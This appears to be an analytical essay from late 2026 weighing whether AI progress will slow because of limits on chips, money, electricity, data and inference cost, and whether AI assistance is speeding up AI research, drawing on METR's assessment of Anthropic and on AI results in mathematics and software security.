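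The forecast could still come true in 2027, and the argument behind it may be right even though the slowdown is late. Ord wrote when pre-training seemed to have stalled, but it has since begun to improve again. If gains from larger models are making up for slowing gains from reinforcement learning, overall progress could continue at the old rate. But pre-training already takes a large share of the budget, so it can't grow a hundredfold for twice the money.

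### Chips, money and electricity

If reinforcement learning and pre-training can grow only as fast as total compute, the next constraint is the supply of chips. Epoch AI finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October 2026, it estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (doubling every nine months), down from about sixfold in 2023. The two estimates are compatible because the total can grow faster than quarterly additions for a while after a surge. But if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will fall towards the same rate. The seven-month doubling time is good evidence that the expansion has not stalled so far, but it is probably too fast to use as a forecast.

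The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, their share starts at 20%, their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the chip industry's output.

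The AI industry as a whole is also taking a growing share of chip factories' output. Wiblin notes that the number of machines that print the most advanced chips is rising by only about 20% a year. AI's supply of chips has grown much faster, partly because manufacturers have diverted production from phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. By 2030, AI is on track to take a very large fraction of all chips and memory, which will leave little to divert. Other parts of the process can run short sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit.

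Prices already suggest a shortage of compute. The cost of a given amount had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade. But between December 2025 and July 2026 the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50%, although much better chips were available.

Money is a softer limit, because investors can decide to spend more. The largest cloud companies spent $156 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues expected more than $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that this spending would exceed the companies' cash flow from operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep increasing it. AI companies' revenue pays for part of the expansion. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year to an annual rate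 of more than $40 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

Once the leading companies can no longer gain share, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the world's AI investment every year, even with cheaper chips. From $1 trillion in 2027, investment would have to reach at least $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. However, it doesn't expect progress to stop in 2029. Flat spending would still add new, better chips each year, and companies can train improved models on a fixed amount of compute.

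Electricity follows a similar pattern. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the consumption of New York state. The record for power at a single site has been doubling every 10 months. The record for computing capacity has been doubling faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's list of planned sites suggests that growth in capacity will slow. The largest site due in July 2026 was to have the capacity of 1.1 million H100 chips. Epoch AI projects that the largest due by January 2028 will have the capacity of 3.7 million, whereas doubling every seven months would give about 6.5 million. Companies could still announce or speed up other sites, but data centres of that size take so long to build that plans for 2027 are largely fixed.

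### Data

Pre-training also needs text. If developers keep the same ratio of text to parameters as their models grow, four times the compute means about twice the parameters and twice the text. If compute grew fourfold every year, the text required would double every year and grow about a thousandfold in ten years, which is faster than people can write it.

The Llama 3.1 models give some idea of what happens when training text runs out. Meta trained all three sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the larger models used more compute without more data. Whitfill and colleagues suspected that this was why gains levelled off at the top of their chart. They recalculated each model's compute as the minimum needed to reach the same loss with the best mix of text and parameters. A single slope then explained 95% of the variation, up from 91%.

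Better text can partly make up for a shortage of new text. Patel and Han concluded that most recent progress in pre-training has come from better data. Reinforcement learning also avoids the shortage in fields with verifiable tasks, where a model can train on its own attempts. A lack of data is therefore a more serious obstacle for skills such as business strategy than for programming.

### The cost of longer thinking

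With reinforcement learning near its limit, Ord expected most further gains to come from letting models think for longer. A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for thinking time whenever someone uses the model. In one example from the first round of reasoning models, the model wrote about 30 times as much before answering, and this contributed more to its improvement than the training did. If every gain in ability required a similar increase, AI could cost more than the people it was supposed to replace.

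Wiblin took this argument seriously in January 2026 but had partly withdrawn it by July. He cites an analysis of METR's tasks by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that the cost of a successful AI run has stayed at about 3% of what it costs to pay a person. Models write far more than they used to mainly because people give them far longer tasks, which also cost more when humans do them. This is a single analysis of one benchmark, which consists entirely of software tasks.

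The 3% figure also means that a company could let a model think for about 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. At the rate Ord gives for AIME, that would raise a score of 20% to about 65%. Gains are smaller on many other tasks, and a company can make this 30-fold increase only once.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand is growing about tenfold, although the demand figure relies on rough proxies such as Google's traffic. If that continues, the best models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones. More recently, Epoch AI found that capacity for agents' long tasks had grown 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw compute but well short of the tenfold growth in demand. A shortage would also affect research, since companies use the same chips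 for research and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on running models for customers.

Falling prices make up for much of this, though mostly for abilities that are no longer new. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A company satisfied with last year's performance therefore gets much better value each year, but one that always wants the best model may not.

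Predictions that AI progress would hit a limit have a poor record so far. Pre-training, reinforcement learning and the cost of running reasoning models were each expected to hold AI back by now, but none has visibly slowed the overall trend. This record is weaker evidence about the late 2020s, because each of those limits applied to one way of using compute and developers could switch to another. Switching would not help if the supply of chips itself grew more slowly.

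### How far better algorithms can compensate

Better algorithms are the strongest reply to the case for a slowdown, because they get more ability out of the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies the value of training compute by about 3.5 each year. Epoch AI gives a similar figure, with models becoming about three times cheaper to develop each year.

If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a tenfold gain takes 11 months. If growth in compute then falls to twofold a year while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows sixfold a year and a tenfold gain takes 15 months, which is a noticeable but fairly mild slowdown.

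In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so it slows as well, from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold. Effective compute then grows only 3.5-fold a year, and a tenfold gain takes 22 months, twice as long as before. It would take 15 months if algorithmic progress stayed at threefold a year. They acknowledge that their assumption about experimental compute is contestable. In an alternative version of the model, progress also depends on the number of researchers, and fast enough growth in research labour, including AI labour, could offset part of the slowdown.

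## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Until recently, only people improved the algorithms that let developers do more with the same chips. Now AI models write most of the code at companies such as Anthropic. According to the feedback hypothesis, this help is speeding up the development of better models, which would then help even more with developing the next ones. This hypothesis is the main explanation for the speed-up that Anthropic appears to have had since late 2025.

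The hypothesis holds only if AI raises researchers' output and the extra output speeds up progress even without more chips. For the effect to build on itself, each new model must add more than enough help to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

### From researchers' output to the pace of progress

Economists use production functions to relate inputs to output. A simple one for AI research is

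pace of progress = labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*)

In this Cobb-Douglas form, labour means the researchers' total effective output, including the effect of AI, and *a* sets how strongly the pace responds to it.

In spring 2026, Todd put the true gain in Anthropic's labour productivity at about 1.6 times, following an estimate by Greenblatt, and estimated that this would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. If compute is unchanged and the pace of progress scales as a power of productivity, these figures imply an exponent of ln 1.2 / ln 1.6 ≈ 0.39. Fourfold productivity would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take about six times the productivity. Greenblatt has also argued for an exponent of roughly 0.55, in which case doubling the pace would take only about 3.5 times the productivity.

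Compute may limit the speed of research more than this Cobb-Douglas equation implies. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with five weeks of work by people followed by five weeks of experiments on the company's chips. If AI makes the people ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks, so it runs 1.8 times as fast. However fast the people become, the project can't take less than five weeks. The equation has no such limit, because in it extra labour can always replace some compute, for example by designing fewer and better experiments.

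| Researchers' output | Pace if *a* = 0.39 | Pace if *a* = 0.55 | Pace if experiments always take half the original time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 times | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 12.6 | 2.0 |

The first and last columns of results barely differ until researchers' output has risen more than fourfold. Early data therefore can't show whether compute will become a limit later.

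Cotra's longer chain of reasoning gives a larger requirement. A model's capability depends on both software, which researchers improve, and the compute used to train it. If both normally contribute equally to progress, software progress has to triple for the total to double (from 1 + 1 to 3 + 1). Cotra estimates that software progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for software progress, the required increase in labour is the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones sooner, so sustaining the faster pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough figure for autumn 2026 is tenfold.

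A tenfold speedup in this sense is much more than having ten times the staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes in the outside world.

### Asking the researchers

When companies ask their staff how much AI helps, the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a precise meaning for "four times as productive". Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but could fit four hours of work into every hour without tiring. The speed-up would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

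Anthropic's researchers gave much higher figures. In February 2026 their median estimate was that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. In April the geometric mean of their estimates for Claude Mythos Preview was fourfold. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that by October some estimates in informal polls on the company's Slack were as high as twelvefold. METR gave those polls little weight because people had not thought much about their answers.

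METR had already criticised an Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. The company used the survey as part of its case that its models could not yet automate research. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the survey did little to support it, so its doubts about such surveys were not limited to those that produced high estimates.

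Answers to METR's (2026) survey of technical workers depended heavily on whether the question was about speed or value. Respondents reported a median speed-up of 3 times but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Speed overstates value when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Even these lower estimates could be too high, because developers in an earlier METR trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

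The increase in Anthropic's figures from 2 to 4 to as much as 12 is probably better evidence than any single figure, since a constant tendency to exaggerate would not produce an increase. But the polls used different questions and respondents, and expectations inside the company may have risen as the models improved.

### Inferring productivity from code

The amount of code engineers produce can be measured without relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had before AI agents. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

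In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold figure might imply. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with code, and that the new code is as good as the old. Under these assumptions, researchers' output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, in a Cobb-Douglas equation with coding and other work as inputs.

Extra code may be useless unless researchers also do more of everything else. To account for this, Kwa tried a more general equation, in which an elasticity, *σ*, sets how easily coding and other work can replace each other, and the estimate hardly changed.

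| *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researchers' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

When coding and other work are hard to swap, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more of their time on other work. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding enormously more productive, which would leave plenty of time for other work. When the two are easy to swap, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. Partly by luck, the two effects nearly cancel when code output has risen about eightfold. The calculation would be less robust for a much larger or smaller increase.

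The quality of the code matters more. In METR's earlier trial, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for finished pieces of work. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. With that increase, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with important code gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Staff may also write programs they barely need because doing so has become easy or fun. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks.

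Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters. The estimate also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

Kwa's central estimate was a multiplier of 2.5 from coding agents alone, though colleagues at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, this would make AI progress about 1.7 times as fast, and with the exponent implied by Todd's figures, about 1.4 times as fast. Both are below two, which is consistent with Anthropic's public statements at the time.

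### Anthropic's threshold of two

Under its safety policy, Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic considers whether overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the reason.

In April Anthropic said that the effect of Mythos Preview was well short of a sustained doubling and came mainly from engineering work, not research judgement. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, considered its research significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident in this assessment because models were saturating its most concrete tests.

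METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it wrote that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

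The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the public wording was technically defensible but misleading. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By autumn Anthropic had changed its position, saying in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's evidence that it already had.

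### METR's assessment

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

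The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 times |

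Anthropic progressed at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, making nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may understate how fast it was progressing then, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading.

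METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI adds about 0.8 times the old pace. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI adds about a quarter of the old pace, and if it is three times as fast, AI adds 1.6 times the old pace. The size of AI's effect is therefore very uncertain even if the 80% is right.

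The 80% is also the least certain of METR's main figures. METR had no decisive evidence for it, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI was contributing. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers reported "signs of life".

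Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that these redactions existed but could not fully describe what they covered. It also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might not agree with METR's conclusion even if they could read all of it.

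METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

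The assessment is the best available evidence that something changed inside Anthropic, because METR saw far more than the public can and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It is much weaker evidence of what caused the change.

### Whether the timing fits

The early part of the speed-up is hard to attribute to AI. The faster AECI trend starts in October 2025, but Todd's figures for the following spring imply that AI was adding only about 20% to the pace. METR accepts that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If the trend has been a single steeper line since then, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other factors faded, which would be quite a coincidence.

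This coincidence is not needed if the pace kept rising during 2026. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that the speed-up was nearer 1.5 times for much of the year and reached 2 only recently. This would also fit Anthropic's estimates from the same period. Mowshowitz notes that the company's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and that a later report, on a Haiku model, gave about 1.7. However, these figures changed partly because Anthropic had more models to include, and there are too few data points to tell whether the trend changed abruptly or gradually.

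Another difficulty is that, by the calculations above, doubling the pace requires each researcher to produce between 3.5 and 10 times as much as before. Greenblatt's April estimate of the gain was 1.6 times, and Kwa's July estimate was 2.5 times. Either researchers' output rose extremely fast between July and October, or those estimates were too low, or AI accounts for less of the speed-up than METR thinks. The twelvefold answers in Anthropic's Slack polls fit the first possibility, but METR itself gave them little weight.

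### Other explanations for the speed-up

Mythos may have been a one-off jump. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's trend line on AECI, while Claude Opus 4.7, from the same spring, was roughly on the line. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which fits the rumour about its size. A company can't keep increasing the size of its models that quickly.

dprkay tested this idea by redrawing METR's chart with a jump at Mythos. The data fitted well, but only if the slope also became about 1.6 times as steep. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, gave 1.7 times. A jump therefore explains part of METR's figure but not all of it. Some of the points on the chart are less independent than they look, because dprkay thinks that two of the unreleased models are versions of models that Anthropic did release.

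More recent public scores are also evidence against a one-time jump followed by a return to the earlier pace. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points more in November than Claude Fable 5 had in June, which is about 27 points a year. At Anthropic's pre-Mythos rate of about 14 points a year, the gain would have been about 6 points. However, Epoch AI changed its method between the two scores, and each score is uncertain by a few points.

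Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. When outsiders converted the AECI score of Mythos Preview to Epoch AI's scale, they got about 161, close to the trend for the whole industry, so its results were remarkable only by Anthropic's standards. Anthropic's gains from reinforcement learning may have arrived late. In support of this, nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when agents were not yet good enough.

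This is probably the strongest alternative to the feedback hypothesis, and the published evidence can't rule it out. METR's finding about training compute is relevant but not decisive, since a company could use reinforcement learning better without its total compute growing faster. Catching up is a less convincing explanation now that Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of the frontier trend, because catching up can only bring a company level with existing models. The explanation also depends on a long delay between Anthropic's first reasoning models and their full benefit, since Anthropic released one in February 2025.

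METR says its estimate could be too high because a slow baseline would make normal progress look fast. Epoch AI's scores only modestly support this explanation. Anthropic progressed about as fast as the frontier in the year before the break, although METR's baseline also includes seven months of an earlier, somewhat slower period.

Anthropic may also have tuned its newer models more closely to the kinds of task in AECI. The index covers well-specified tasks that a program or another model can mark, so scores could start rising twice as fast without a similar change in how well models do messier work. Anthropic's models also now score near the top on many of its internal benchmarks, which adds to the uncertainty.

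Some Anthropic researchers name causes other than AI. Of the 11 quoted in METR's assessment, two mentioned hiring, and one of those two thought it the most important factor. Another favoured an explanation that the published version gives only as a "redacted non-AI factor". With an exponent of 0.39, doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace by about 30% if AI labour and human labour are interchangeable. But Anthropic was growing before October 2025 too, so hiring explains an acceleration only if hiring itself sped up or brought in unusually good people.

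### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI assistance is the cause, other companies that use it heavily should also speed up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows that use there has grown quickly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time until June, but by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that the value of this use has recently doubled about once a month.

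These figures measure inputs to research rather than results. An agent's day of work may produce nothing useful, and running many agents at once may not speed up tasks that must be done in sequence. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per researcher is at its highest since it began counting in January 2025, but its supply of compute grew over the same period. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

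Its data give some idea of which tasks those are. More than half of the successful agent jobs that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and they were more useful for fixing problems with research infrastructure. Several teams that held help sessions for colleagues with failing experiments had fewer visitors in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Although this work is routine, having agents do it could matter a lot if researchers used to wait days for help.

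OpenAI's public results show less acceleration than Anthropic's. Its best ECI score rose by about 18 points a year between December 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or by about 14 using Astra's original score, and the industry's trend since 2024 is also 14. This is at most weak evidence against the feedback hypothesis, because OpenAI's agents did not work more hours than its staff until June, and research takes months to reach a finished model. OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen much faster since February, which fits the hypothesis better. But the faster fall began when agent use was still fairly modest, and OpenAI may have been recovering from two slow years.

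The evidence from Google DeepMind is thinner. The internal figures that Naam cites suggest that AI may help Google's researchers less than its test scores imply. But the figures concern the length of tasks and do not show whether Google's research has sped up.

### Whether the effect compounds

A company can get a large, lasting benefit from AI without progress accelerating. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one compared with how much harder the next one is.

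Suppose that each doubling of AI's efficiency takes 60% more research effort than the one before. If better models raise research output by 80% with each doubling, the second doubling takes 89% (1.6/1.8) as long as the first, the third takes 79% as long as the first, and progress keeps accelerating. If the models raise output by only 40%, each doubling takes 14% longer than the last, and progress slows despite AI's growing help. Companies can delay that slowdown by hiring people and buying chips, as they have done so far.

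Nobody has measured either percentage well enough to say which case applies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no compute or data bottleneck holding Anthropic back. This is a reason to take compounding seriously, but it describes the company at about double its old pace. People in the ten-week project above would see little sign of a ceiling while their own work still took up a good part of the time, but at ten times their old speed they would spend ten-elevenths of the project waiting for experiments.

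## Evidence from mathematics, software security, revenue and productivity

The evidence discussed so far comes from tests or from estimates inside a few companies. AI also produces results that nobody set up as a measurement, such as proofs of open problems, reports of software flaws, sales and finished programs. A developer can't improve these by training a model on a popular benchmark. But they depend on how many people use AI, how hard they search for proofs and flaws, and what they will pay, so a sudden rise doesn't necessarily mean that models suddenly got better.

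### From competition problems to open problems

Mathematics gives the clearest sequence of dates:

- July 2025: experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was enough for a gold medal.
- Later in 2025: OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The answers were already in print. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) quotes the mathematician who runs the list of problems, who called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".
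- August 2026: Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but the attempt led to a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns.
- September 2026: OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI released more than 700 papers written by AI, which it said solved over 300 important open problems, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026).
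- Late October 2026: OpenAI announced a proof of half of another Millennium Prize problem, on Yang–Mills theory.
- 20 November 2026: an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude.
- 2 December 2026: Anthropic released Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem.

In under 17 months, AI went from solving problems that gifted teenagers solve in an afternoon to solving problems that professionals had failed to solve for decades. People still contributed to each of the last three results, but in a different way each time.

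The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had planned since student days to work on it. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude supplied much of the technical argument, including parts in an area where Alpöge admits to having little expertise. The work took about six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that its timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October.

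This proof is more informative about the pace of progress than most single results because Claude failed at the problem in August and helped solve it about three months later. But in between, Alpöge had found a promising approach and OpenAI had published a useful argument, so better models may explain only part of the difference.

Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Solving the prize problem requires proving that the quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's model supplied the proof that the theory is well defined, but the question about mass is still open. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that OpenAI recruited outside experts to understand and check the proof, trace the earlier work it used and decide how to release it.

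Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, but people have to judge whether the theorem is the one announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The expert committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction relies on.

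People seem to have contributed least to the result on the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and an invariant subspace is a smaller part of it, such as a line or a plane, that the rule maps into itself. The axis of a rotation in ordinary space is one example. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space, has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

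### Why computer-checked proof suits AI

All three of these proofs exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Such checking removes one of the main weaknesses of AI on long tasks, that small mistakes accumulate. The agent in the first section that gets 98% of steps right finishes only 13% of 100-step jobs. If a checker catches each wrong step and the agent can try again, it will finish nearly all of them, with an average of only about 102 attempts in total for the 100 steps.

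A checker also makes rare successes useful. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. With 5,000 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker would identify. Business strategies have no such checker, so if a model wrote 5,000 of them and about five were good, someone would have to read through them to find the good ones.

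Checking also lets people trust a proof that none of them has read. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the files, two tools confirmed that the final theorem matched the vetted statement, and several independent programs checked the proof itself.

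Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check on university computers found no errors in the proof. Within five days of the announcement, Anthropic staff and Claude had cut the proof to 76,000 lines, and that version also passed. Explaining the proof in ordinary mathematical language is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

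Lean can't verify that a formal statement expresses the intended theorem. According to Novaknown, around 38 of the about 290 machine-checked files that came with OpenAI's October papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed. OpenAI also withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error. For the invariant subspace problem, Go Check Yourself made sure the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians already had counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces.

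### What the proofs show about pace

The number of problems solved is a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing. Of 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers. One argument can also solve several problems. OpenAI's October proof of the local smoothing conjecture settled two other well-known conjectures. Companies also publish successes without saying how many problems they tried, so a rise in proofs could come from more attempts.

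Companies could also have picked problems that happened to be easy for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis rules this out, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. That is a good answer, at least for this problem, but a proof shows only that AI had passed a certain level by a certain date, not how fast it was improving.

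Together, these results leave little doubt that AI got much better at mathematics during 2026. Scores on FrontierMath also rose, from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). But a steadily improving model would also produce a burst of famous results when it passed the level of the best mathematicians, because many problems of about that difficulty have been open for a long time and could all be solved within a few months.

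### More flaws found in software

Security researchers record software flaws in a public catalogue, where each gets a number known as a CVE. By mid-November 2026 they had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

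Disclosures of serious flaws jumped more suddenly. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity disclosures from 21 notable organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Claude Mythos. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos Preview could find flaws on its own, and that companies in its Project Glasswing programme were already using it to find and fix them.

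The number of flaws people find with a model depends on how good the model is, how much code they search and how many flaws are left. Suppose a model spots 20% of the flaws in any code it examines, and a company has it examine a tenth of its code. It finds 2% of the company's flaws. A model twice as good would find 4%, or 12% if it also examined three times as much code. The number of flaws found would then be six times as high, although the model is only twice as good.

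The two causes are hard to separate, because companies search more when a better model makes searching worthwhile. Monthly totals can't provide a fair comparison, which would require running the old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

A spike in disclosures is also likely for two other reasons that have little to do with how fast models are improving. The first thorough search of an old program finds flaws that have built up over many years, so later searches find fewer even if the models keep getting better. Companies also tend to keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, so June's disclosures probably include flaws found in earlier months.

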